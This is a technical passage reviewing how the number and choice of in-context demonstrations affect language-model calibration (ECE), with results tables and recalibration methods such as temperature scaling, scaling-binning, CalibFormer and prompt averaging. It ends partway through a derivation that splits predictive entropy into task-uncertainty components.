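Zhang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from zero to eight on LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. They drew demonstrations at random for each test input, repeated each experiment ten times and computed ECE with ten bins. These are their averages for the version with 30 billion weights:

| Task | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 8 demonstrations | ECE with 0, 1 and 8 demonstrations |
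|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.607, 0.930, 0.964 | 0.083, 0.163, 0.080 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.370, 0.830, 0.855 | 0.261, 0.043, 0.047 |
| CB (does a statement follow from a passage: true, false or neither) | 0.500, 0.696, 0.796 | 0.069, 0.312, 0.181 |
| RTE (a similar task with two answers) | 0.672, 0.742, 0.752 | 0.023, 0.051, 0.058 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning, five options) | 0.356, 0.589, 0.653 | 0.048, 0.232, 0.289 |
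| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.386, 0.561, 0.662 | 0.036, 0.231, 0.191 |
| StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several facts) | 0.450, 0.619, 0.665 | 0.204, 0.154, 0.152 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as showing that calibration first gets worse and then better as demonstrations are added. On five of the seven tasks, one demonstration raised both accuracy and ECE. The evidence for later improvement is weaker. Among those five tasks, ECE returned to its starting level by the eighth demonstration only on SST-2, and on CommonsenseQA it ended six times as high as it began. On the other two tasks, ECE fell with the first demonstration. The fall was sharp on AG News, where ECE then stayed low, and small on StrategyQA, where it then barely moved. AG News did follow the pattern with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, where ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.225 with two demonstrations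 and fell to 0.075 with eight.

A low ECE without demonstrations often doesn't mean that the model performs well. On CommonsenseQA, the model chose the right one of five options 35.6% of the time, and a model that does little better than guessing is well calibrated if its confidence is equally low. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that ECE fell steadily as the number of demonstrations increased. Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with this finding and note that models with fewer than 30 billion weights may perform poorly without demonstrations.

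ECE rose on both SST-2 and CommonsenseQA, but the model was mostly underconfident on SST-2 with one demonstration and overconfident on CommonsenseQA. In the SST-2 case, 93.0% of answers were right and ECE was 0.163. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of that ECE, and underconfidence must account for the other 0.093 or more. A user who sends uncertain answers to a human reviewer would waste the reviewer's time on SST-2 and miss errors on CommonsenseQA.

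Some of the underconfidence may come from probability that the model gave to words that are not labels. Without demonstrations, its average confidence on AG News was 0.214. AG News has four labels, so if their probabilities added up to one, the top label would have at least 0.25. The probabilities therefore can't have been normalized over the labels alone. One demonstration, which shows the model what an answer looks like, raised average confidence to 0.821, and seven more raised it only to 0.865.

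The exact ECE values are uncertain, because a second table in the same paper reports the same accuracies for SST-2 but different ECEs of 0.106, 0.339 and 0.287 with zero, one and eight demonstrations. ECE rises with the first demonstration in both tables, but it returns to its starting level only in the first table.

### Copies of one demonstration

Adding demonstrations makes a prompt longer and also gives the model more information about the task. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues filled SST-2 prompts for LLaMA-7B with copies of one review. They repeated the label with every copy in one version and gave it only once, at the end, in the other.

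| Prompt with eight reviews | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different reviews, each with its label | 0.954 | 0.064 |
| One review and its label, eight times | 0.820 | 0.111 |
| One review eight times, its label once | 0.607 | 0.219 |

With a single demonstration, accuracy was 0.740 and ECE was 0.098. Seven different reviews improved both. Seven copies of the labelled review improved accuracy by less and made ECE slightly worse, perhaps because they reinforce the answer format without adding information about how to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Seven unlabelled copies made both worse. These three prompts had about the same number of reviews, so the improvement in calibration here came from new labelled information.

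### Explanations and further training

On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, the demonstrations contained written explanations, so the model wrote its own explanation before it answered (chain-of-thought prompting). With four demonstrations, LLaMA-30B answered 64.4% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.283. If all of that calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 93%.

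For example, one question is about what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do, and the correct option is "analyse". LLaMA-30B generated an explanation that ruled out seeing and hearing but included the claim that such a person could "go somewhere to see things", and it chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 0.972. That probability is conditional on the explanation. It measures how naturally the answer follows from the text the model has just generated, so it can be as high after a wrong explanation as after a right one. In a sample of 100 reasoning questions, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models and longer prompts produced more wrong answers with high confidence.

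They conclude that explanations damage calibration, but their main comparison does not isolate the effect, because the tasks with explanations were also harder than the classification tasks without them. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a comparison on the same questions, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model. Asking the model to think step by step, without giving it any worked examples, hardly changed its ECE (from 30.3% to 29.6%) but made it more overconfident on average.

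Newer models trained to reason at length do not show the same weakness, at least in the confidence they state in words. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached. Each model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables gave the actual probability. Five reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, had an average ECE of 0.037. Six chat models, among them GPT-4o, had an average of 0.150. The two groups guessed almost equally well, so the difference came from their confidence, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. Both groups had instructions to work step by step, so the difference probably comes from their training. Calculating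 a probability helps on this task, so the advantage may be smaller on other questions.

The same experiments suggest why extra demonstrations can push a model towards underconfidence. Across six sets of questions, the eleven models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists find the same pattern in people, and Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence changing too little with difficulty. If so, a demonstration that makes a task easier would raise accuracy more than confidence, as happened with LLaMA-30B on SST-2. The experiments used only one-shot prompts, so they did not test this explanation directly.

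Fine-tuning for instructions or conversation also affects calibration. Zhang and colleagues averaged results over prompts with zero to eight demonstrations and found that Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat were more accurate than their base models but less well calibrated. The effect varied by task. With eight demonstrations on AG News, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 had an ECE of 0.053 and its chat version 0.127. The demonstrations had helped the chat version only a little, since its ECE without any was 0.164. On CB, also with eight demonstrations, the chat version was better calibrated than the base model, with an ECE of 0.170 against 0.222.

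### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Models that can read tens of thousands of tokens have room for many more than eight demonstrations. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested up to 256 demonstrations on AG News, up to 128 on SST-2 and CommonsenseQA, and up to 240 on puzzles in which the model must work out the order of three, five or seven objects from clues.

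To measure uncertainty, Wang, Sheng and colleagues ran the model on each question with six different sets of demonstrations, averaged the resulting probabilities and took the entropy of the average. They split this total into the average entropy under a single set and a remainder that comes from disagreement between sets. For example, if two sets give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for "Positive", the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.53. The researchers call the average entropy epistemic uncertainty and the disagreement aleatoric, the reverse of the usual assignment.

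As the number of demonstrations increased, total entropy fell on average and accuracy rose, but the change in entropy varied between questions. The next table gives the percentages of questions on which entropy fell and rose, compared with a prompt of four demonstrations. On the remaining questions, it changed too little to count.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B (fell, rose) | Mistral-7B-v0.2 (fell, rose) | Qwen1.5-7B (fell, rose) |
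|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 128 | 90.8, 8.7 | 78.8, 16.5 | 83.8, 12.6 |
| SST-2, 128 | 92.1, 5.6 | 90.0, 8.6 | 71.8, 2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, 128 | 81.2, 16.6 | 36.0, 23.6 | 15.0, 72.6 |
| Three objects, 240 | 62.3, 34.5 | 81.6, 9.6 | 36.0, 60.8 |
| Five objects, 240 | 83.8, 13.1 | 79.2, 15.4 | 69.2, 15.4 |
| Seven objects, 240 | 83.3, 15.3 | 96.5, 1.2 | 52.5, 45.3 |

The first few demonstrations produced most of the reduction in entropy on the easier tasks, but entropy on the puzzles barely changed until the prompt contained at least a hundred demonstrations. Qwen1.5-7B became less certain on most CommonsenseQA questions and most three-object puzzles. Repeating the same four or ten examples did not reduce entropy below its level with a single copy of the set, which is consistent with the result of copying reviews in LLaMA-7B's prompts.

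Lower entropy is an improvement only if accuracy also rises, which did not always happen. On the seven-object puzzles, Mistral's predictions became more certain on 96.5% of the questions but no more accurate on them. In some cases, entropy became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Wang, Sheng and colleagues used entropy to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B was right on CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.563 with one demonstration to 0.798 with 128, but for Mistral it stayed at about 0.73.

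They did not report ECE, but a lower bound on overconfidence can be calculated from their figures for a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If a distribution has an entropy of H bits, its top label has a probability of at least 1 − H/2. With 256 demonstrations on AG News, the average entropy was 0.065. If the logarithms are natural, this is 0.094 bits, so average confidence was at least 95.3%. Accuracy was 90.5%, so the model was overconfident by at least 4.8 points, provided both figures describe the same predictions. With two demonstrations, confidence was at least 89.3% by the same calculation, and accuracy was 87.6%. Going from two demonstrations to 256 made the model more accurate and much more certain, but did not remove its overconfidence.

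The choice of demonstrations can still matter in long prompts. On the five-object puzzles, the part of this model's entropy that came from disagreement between demonstration sets was 0.116 with one demonstration and 0.121 with 240. On AG News it fell from 0.091 with two demonstrations to 0.039 with 256, a drop that accounted for more than half of the total reduction in entropy.

Accuracy does not always keep rising with more demonstrations either. In the algebra experiments in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 levelled off at around ten demonstrations and mostly declined beyond fifty.

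### When two calibration measures disagree

Whether more demonstrations improve calibration can depend on the measure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in text-davinci-003's prompts and found that ECE fell while another measure, MacroCE, did not. MacroCE gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence over right answers) + ½ × (average confidence over wrong answers)

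Rearranging the formula shows what it responds to:

MacroCE = ½ × [1 − (average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong)]

MacroCE depends only on the difference between the model's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.80 each and gets 60 right, so its ECE is 0.20. With more demonstrations, it gets 75 right at a confidence of 0.85 each, and ECE falls to 0.10. MacroCE is 0.50 both times, because the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Even if its confidence were 0.75 and ECE zero, MacroCE would still be 0.50. MacroCE is therefore closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration in the usual sense.

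Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suggest that demonstrations help the model answer questions it is able to solve, which brings accuracy closer to confidence. On questions it cannot solve, demonstrations may raise its confidence without producing a correct answer. LLaMA's growing number of confident errors on reasoning questions fits this account. The size of the effect is harder to judge because some MacroCE values in the paper exceed 100%, which is impossible for an average of errors between 0 and 1.

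### Random and similar demonstrations

More recent measurements also show that the number of demonstrations has a limited effect. Dhar and colleagues averaged the ECE of Phi-4-mini-instruct, Gemma-4-E4B-IT and Qwen-3.5-9B over eight tasks, without recalibration, and got 19.0% with 3 to 10 demonstrations and 18.1% with 5 to 15. The overlap between the two ranges makes the difference smaller. ECE varied erratically on individual tasks. On the test of when to call an external tool, it got worse as demonstrations increased, although accuracy was stable.

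The choice of demonstrations had a clearer effect. Dhar and colleagues compared random demonstrations with the labelled examples most similar to the test input, measuring similarity with embeddings from a separate, small model. The percentages below are averages of smoothed ECE, so they are not directly comparable with the ten-bin figures for LLaMA.

| Model | Tasks | ECE, random demonstrations | ECE, similar demonstrations |
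|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 8 | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 8 | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 8 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 12.2% | 10.2% |

Most of Gemini's improvement came from the tool-calling test, where ECE fell from 17.7% to 11.0%. Average ECE on the other three tasks barely changed.

For Phi-4-mini, the improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose from an average of 59.0% to 69.8% with similar demonstrations. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, confidence rose from about 85% to 88%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed but did not close. The largest gains were on tasks with many labels. On a task that involved recognising which of 60 things a user wants from an assistant, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 83.0% and ECE halved, from 21.2% to 10.7%. The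 nearest neighbours of a request are likely to include the right label, which random demonstrations often leave out.

The clearest exception is the task of spotting counterfactual statements in product reviews, such as a wish that the product had been better. Similar demonstrations raised ECE on this task from 15.3% to 17.1% for Phi-4-mini, from 14.2% to 18.9% for Gemma and from 7.8% to 9.3% for Gemini. Qwen's ECE fell slightly, but Brier scores got worse for all four models. A likely reason is that reviews of similar products have similar embeddings whether or not they contain a counterfactual, so the selected demonstrations resemble the test sentence in subject but don't indicate its label. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the task fell by 1.4 points while its implied confidence stayed at about 93%.

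Predictions can improve overall even when calibration gets worse. When Qwen sorted harmful prompts into 15 categories, similar demonstrations raised ECE from 16.3% to 18.4% but improved the Brier score from 0.505 to 0.437. The Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination, and gains in these outweighed the loss in calibration. A user who acts directly on the stated probabilities would still need to correct them.

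Retrieved demonstrations can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when retrieved examples replaced random ones, in settings where the model already did better without demonstrations. The retrieved examples came from problems that the model sometimes failed, and their solutions were much longer. The paper attributes the loss to the prompt's length and to demonstrations that distract the model from the question.

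## Recalibrating confidence from the demonstrations themselves

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidences to match its accuracy more closely. Unlike label-bias correction, it usually leaves the answers unchanged. The standard methods learn the adjustment from extra labelled examples, which few-shot users rarely have. Newer methods learn it from the labelled demonstrations already in the prompt.

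### Temperature scaling and scaling-binning

Temperature scaling recomputes a trained model's label probabilities with a new temperature T, using the same formula as CLIP:

qⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

The scores zⱼ, called logits, can be the logarithms of the label probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Neither changes the ranking of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose the T that maximises the likelihood of the true labels on held-out examples.

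In the earlier example of twenty predictions, seven of the ten answers at 0.9 confidence were right, and six of the ten at 0.6. If there are two labels, the best temperature is 2.44, which lowers the confidences to 0.71 and 0.54. ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.035, but not to zero, because the answers that were at 0.6 are now underconfident. A single temperature can remove overconfidence that all predictions share, but not errors that differ between groups.

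Temperature scaling fits only one number, which is an advantage when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits a weight for every pair of classes, raised the ECE to 25.5%, with too few held-out images (5,000) to fit its roughly 10,000 weights.

Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, combined the two ideas in a method called scaling-binning. It splits the labelled data into three parts, one for each step:

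1. Fit a smooth function g that turns a confidence c into a probability of being right. The best g minimises Σ (y − g(c))², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Choose B bins so that each contains the same number of values g(c).
3. Replace every value in a bin with the average of the values g(c) in that bin.

Scaling-binning gives every prediction in a bin the average of the bin's fitted values, so if those values are 0.68, 0.71 and 0.74, each prediction gets a confidence of 0.71. Histogram binning averages the labels instead, which is much noisier because each label is 0 or 1. To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs a number of examples proportional to B/ε², while scaling-binning needs about 1/ε² + B. With ten bins and an ε of 0.05, that is 4,000 compared with 410, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

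Binning also makes the remaining error measurable. After temperature scaling, confidence can take any value, and ECE underestimates the error because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with a smooth function and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with finer bins. After scaling-binning with ten bins, a user can check the accuracy of each of the ten remaining confidence values. However, confidence no longer ranks predictions within the same bin.

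### Recalibrating LLaMA 2 with extra labels

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on LLaMA-2-7B (2023), using prompts with zero to eight demonstrations. They fitted each method in three ways: once on prompts without demonstrations, separately for each number of demonstrations, and separately for each fixed prompt. The table shows ECE averaged over six prompt lengths, recalculated from the paper's individual results because several of its printed averages do not match those results.

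| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature, fitted per number of demonstrations | Temperature, fitted per prompt | Scaling-binning, fitted per number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| AG News | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| CB | 0.209 | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.098 |
| RTE | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.095 |

Scaling-binning nearly eliminated the measured calibration error on SST-2 and AG News and halved it on CB. On RTE, it helped less than fitting a temperature to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods only by ECE, so the results do not show whether the binned confidences still separated right answers from wrong ones.

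A correction fitted to one kind of prompt worked less well on another. Scaling-binning fitted on prompts without demonstrations had an average ECE of 0.052 on SST-2, five times the error when it was fitted separately for each number of demonstrations. On AG News, a temperature fitted on prompts without demonstrations raised average ECE from 0.091 to 0.108.

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error least where the error was highest. With one demonstration on SST-2, ECE fell only from 0.223 to 0.197. This may be because a single demonstration tilts predictions towards its own label. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, but it cannot remove a preference for one label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may differ from ordinary supervised learning, where temperature scaling works well. Temperature scaling worked much better on other models,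 as described below, so the weak effect may be specific to LLaMA 2 or to these prompts.

Both methods need many more labels than a few-shot prompt contains. Zhang and colleagues used each task's training split but didn't report how many examples they took from it. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images in one comparison, which is 125 times as many examples as an eight-shot prompt contains. For ImageNet, they used 25,000 to fit the function and choose the bins.

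### Fitting a temperature to the demonstrations

Just before the label of the fourth demonstration, a language model has processed three complete demonstrations and the fourth input, so its probabilities for that label are a three-shot prediction with a known answer. An eight-shot prompt therefore contains eight predictions that can be checked, made with zero to seven demonstrations. If the model's average confidence on them is 0.95 but only five are right, a confidence of 0.95 on the test input is probably too high.

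Dhar and colleagues tested two ways of fitting a temperature to such predictions. One uses the predictions just described. If zᵢ are the scores for demonstration i given the demonstrations before it, and yᵢ is its label, the temperature is

T = argmin over T of −Σᵢ log softmax(zᵢ / T)[yᵢ]

where softmax is the formula for qⱼ above and the square brackets pick out the probability of the true label. The other way predicts each demonstration from a random half of the remaining ones. Every prediction then has the same number of demonstrations behind it, but the model has to run once more for each demonstration.

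In both cases, a handful of labels determines the temperature, so it can take extreme values. If the model's top answer is right on every demonstration, the likelihood keeps rising as T falls towards zero. The search used by Dhar and colleagues stops at T = 0.01, where even a confidence of 0.6 becomes practically 1. Good models would often reach this limit. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each demonstration, gets all five right in 59% of prompts.

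### CalibFormer

CalibFormer, the network that Dhar and colleagues developed, learns from other tasks how much a few right or wrong predictions should change confidence. It describes each position in the prompt, including the test input, with five numbers:

1. the probability of the model's top label at this position
2. the probability of its second label
3. whether its answer at the previous position was right (1) or wrong (0)
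4. the probability it gave to the true label at the previous position
5. the squared shortfall of that probability from 1

Suppose the model gave "Negative" a probability of 0.1 on the second film review, whose label was "Negative", and now gives the third review 0.8 for "Positive" and 0.2 for "Negative". The five numbers for the third position are 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.81. Nothing comes before the first position, so its last three numbers are fixed at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The numbers contain nothing about the text or the label names, so one network can serve different tasks and models.

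A small transformer with 0.61 million weights reads these numbers in order. At each position, it uses only the labels of earlier demonstrations to output the probability that the language model's answer at that position is right. Its output for the test input is the new confidence.

The method then adjusts the other labels' probabilities by searching for the temperature that gives the top label exactly the new confidence. If the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the new confidence is 0.70, the required temperature is 1.94 and the new probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. (Dhar and colleagues multiply the scores by T instead of dividing, so their T would be 0.515.) The answer always stays the same. This is a limitation when there are two labels and CalibFormer predicts a confidence of 0.4, which implies that the other label is more likely. No temperature can lower the top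 label's probability below 0.5, so the method reports a confidence of about 0.5.

Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on predictions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b for ten classification tasks with 2 to 70 labels. For each pair of model and task, they generated 5,000 prompts with 20 demonstrations, half chosen at random and half by similarity to the test input. They excluded the first five positions from the training loss so that the network would rely on evidence from the prompt rather than memorised typical accuracies.

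The three models were overconfident in similar ways, so Dhar and colleagues also altered some of the training data. They flattened the predictions in some prompts by a random temperature, and in others they replaced the true labels with labels drawn from the model's own flattened probabilities. Mild flattening produces labels that mostly agree with the model, as they would if it were well calibrated, while strong flattening produces labels that often contradict it. Training took less than half an hour on one Nvidia B200 processor. A user needs no labels beyond the demonstrations, but training requires large labelled datasets.

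### Results on new models and tasks

The tests used four models and eight tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives smoothed ECE averaged over four tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash and over all eight for the other models.

| Model | Demonstrations | Uncorrected | Temperature from earlier demonstrations | Temperature from random halves | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | random | 25.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
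| Phi-4-mini-instruct | similar | 18.3% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | random | 20.9% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | similar | 18.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | random | 10.2% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | similar | 8.3% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | random | 12.2% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | similar | 10.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 4.0% |

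CalibFormer had the lowest average in every row. One of the training models was an earlier Qwen, but the improvement was at least as large for models from other families, so it does not depend on the evaluated model being related to a training model.

For Phi-4-mini with random demonstrations, a temperature fitted to the demonstrations achieved about 90% of CalibFormer's reduction in ECE. For Qwen, which was better calibrated, it achieved only about half. With random demonstrations, the temperature from earlier demonstrations also worsened Qwen's Brier score from 0.308 to 0.321, while CalibFormer improved it to 0.298. Gemini's Brier score worsened from 0.246 to 0.261 with the temperature and improved to 0.223 with CalibFormer. A likely reason is that each prompt gets its own temperature from a few labels, and chance differences between these temperatures make confidence worse at separating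 right answers from wrong ones.

Most of CalibFormer's advantage seems to come from learning across tasks, and little from the transformer. Dhar and colleagues replaced it with simpler methods and averaged the results over the three open models, with 5 to 15 demonstrations:

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 18.12% |
| Isotonic regression (a step function that never decreases) | 11.06% |
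| Beta calibration (a smooth curve with a few parameters) | 8.56% |
| Logistic regression | 5.74% |
| Transformer (CalibFormer) | 5.41% |

The logistic regression used seven numbers: the top two probabilities for the test input and the averages of the five features over the demonstrations. It achieved 97% of the transformer's reduction in ECE, although the averages discard the order in which right and wrong predictions occurred. The remaining difference was statistically significant but would rarely matter in practice. A transformer given only the model's confidence and whether its previous answer was right reached an ECE of 5.47%, almost as low as with all five features.

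Other changes raised ECE more. Training on half the data raised it to 5.83%, and training the network to output a temperature instead of a confidence raised it to 7.50%. Giving the network embeddings of the input texts as additional input raised ECE to 8.46%, apparently because the network memorised the training tasks.

CalibFormer can make a well-calibrated model worse. With similar demonstrations, Qwen's ECE rose from 4.3% to 6.3% on spotting counterfactual statements and from 4.4% to 5.6% on medical exam questions. Dhar and colleagues consider most such differences within the margin of error, but the first increase is larger than the reported spread across runs, about one percentage point. Both versions of temperature scaling did more harm on these two tasks. Dhar and colleagues recommend CalibFormer as a default because users rarely know in advance whether a model is well calibrated on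 their task. The recommendation is reasonable given the averages, but the method has no theoretical guarantee, and a user with only a few labels cannot check whether it has helped.

The method works only for classification, because it needs a fixed set of labels and a clear right answer. It also needs the model's probabilities at every demonstration, which some commercial services do not return for text in the prompt. With those services, the user must make one extra call per demonstration, so an eight-shot prediction takes nine calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only commercial model tested.

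### Methods that need retraining

Two earlier methods also train a small network to correct predictions, but their networks do not transfer as widely. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a network to predict a suitable temperature from a language model's internal features. Each training step picks one of several tasks at random and updates the network using the loss on a batch of labelled examples from that task. The trained network can then handle a new task without labels from it. However, internal features differ between language models, so the network must be retrained for each one, and it cannot be used with models whose internal features are inaccessible.

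*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes surprise calibration, which, like CalibFormer, uses the predictions on earlier demonstrations. For each demonstration, it records −log p for the true label and log p for every other label, where p is the probability the model gave that label. If a review is negative and the model gave "Negative" a probability of 0.1 and "Positive" 0.9, the entry for "Negative" is 2.30 and the entry for "Positive" is −0.11. A small recurrent network takes these numbers in order and outputs an adjustment to each label's score.

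The adjustment can change the answer, and Dhar and colleagues say it is meant to improve accuracy, not calibration, which puts it closer to label-bias correction. It needs a separate network for each combination of language model and task. Dhar and colleagues tried to extend it to tasks with different numbers of labels, but it did not generalise. They left both methods out of their comparison, so their results do not show how either compares with CalibFormer on the same tasks.

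### Averaging over several prompts

A different approach runs the model on several versions of the prompt and combines the answers, without using the demonstrations' labels to check them. Permutation averaging takes the mean of the label probabilities over N random orders of the same demonstrations:

p̄(y) = (1/N) Σₙ p(y | test input, order n)

Averaging the model's predictions over every order of the demonstrations would make the result independent of their order. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 orders, so in practice a user samples a few. If three orders give "Positive" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the average is 0.70, and the disagreement between orders lowers the confidence. If all three give 0.95, the average is 0.95 even if the model is usually wrong in such cases.

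The results of Dhar and colleagues show this limitation. Averaging over five orders reduced Phi-4-mini's ECE from 25.7% to 21.4% with random demonstrations and from 18.3% to 14.1% with similar ones. It also raised accuracy by just under one percentage point, which temperature scaling and CalibFormer cannot do. On medical questions with random demonstrations, ECE barely changed, from 21.8% to 21.2%, presumably because the model was equally overconfident in every order. Averaging required five runs of the model per test input, and with random demonstrations its ECE of 21.4% was still more than twice the 9.1% obtained by fitting a temperature to the demonstrations.

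Self-ensembling varies more than the order. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, changed the demonstrations, the wording of the instruction, or both, and compared three ways of combining the predictions. Suppose three prompts give "Positive" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4:

- Majority vote picks the label with the most support and averages the predictions that agree with it. The answer is "Positive" with a confidence of 0.85.
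- The mean gives "Positive" 0.70.
- The maximum method takes the highest probability that each label received, here 0.9 for "Positive" and 0.6 for "Negative", and divides by their sum. "Positive" gets 0.60.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Flan-T5-large, a Google model from 2022 with 783 million weights, using three demonstrations. The next table shows ECE when both the demonstrations and the wording varied. The last column shows ECE after temperature scaling with extra labelled data. Its figures come from a separate single run with nearly the same uncorrected ECE.

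| Task | One prompt | Majority vote | Mean | Maximum | Temperature scaling with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, five grades | 0.183 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| Hate speech, three classes | 0.271 | 0.278 | 0.237 | 0.160 | 0.068 |
| Party manifestos, eight topics | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.354 | 0.193 | 0.080 |

The maximum method reduced ECE most, but macro-F1 fell from 37.6 to 33.8 on the film reviews and from 13.0 to 11.2 on the manifestos. The method lowers confidence partly because one favourable prompt is enough to give a label a high value, which tends to make the normalised probabilities more even. This helps an overconfident model but could make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

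Temperature scaling gave lower ECE on all three tasks, but it needed labelled data for each model and prompt setting. Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that it failed when they fitted it on a batch with very unequal numbers of each label. A small random set of demonstrations can easily be unbalanced in the same way. The researchers point out that users can average over prompts first and then recalibrate the result.

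Some of their ECE values cannot be right, so the exact figures are less trustworthy. For example, they report 94.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.907 on SST-2 without demonstrations. The probabilities of the two labels add up to one, so confidence is never below 0.5 and ECE could not exceed about 0.53 at that accuracy.

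## Separating noise in the task from lack of knowledge

More demonstrations can reduce epistemic uncertainty about what the task is, but not aleatoric uncertainty from noise in the task. Most methods for separating the two assume that in-context learning works like Bayesian inference, in which a model starts with a probability for each possible task and updates these probabilities with each demonstration.

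### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain how ordinary training text could produce this behaviour. Short biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it recognises that it is reading a biography. A prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" fits the same pattern, which makes "Polish" a likely continuation of "Marie Curie was". If θ stands for the hidden task, D for the demonstrations and x for the test input, the prediction is an average over tasks:

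p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(θ | D) · p(y | x, θ)

The weight p(θ | D) is the probability of task θ given the demonstrations D. As demonstrations accumulate, the weight should concentrate on the right task.

Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, a language model's top label becomes the best possible one in a simplified setting. Each training document in this setting comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. The proof assumes that the language model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's task occurs in it. Each demonstration must also carry more information about the task than the prompt loses through unnatural joins, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". The result covers only the top label, so it does not imply that the probabilities are calibrated.

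They also trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five hidden tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one task or when the prompt used a task absent from training. In this setting, the models recognised tasks but did not learn new ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings to large language models.

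### Splitting the entropy

If the prediction is an average over tasks, its entropy splits into two parts. Let w_θ be the weight of task θ, p_θ the prediction under that task and p̄ the average prediction. The entropy of the average is

H(p̄) = −Σ_θ w_θ Σ_y p_θ(y) log p̄(y)

Replacing log p̄(y) with log p_θ(y) − log [p_θ(y) / p̄(y)] gives

H(p̄) = Σ_θ w_θ H(p_θ) + Σ_θ w_θ Σ_y p_θ(y) log [p_θ(y) / p̄(y)]

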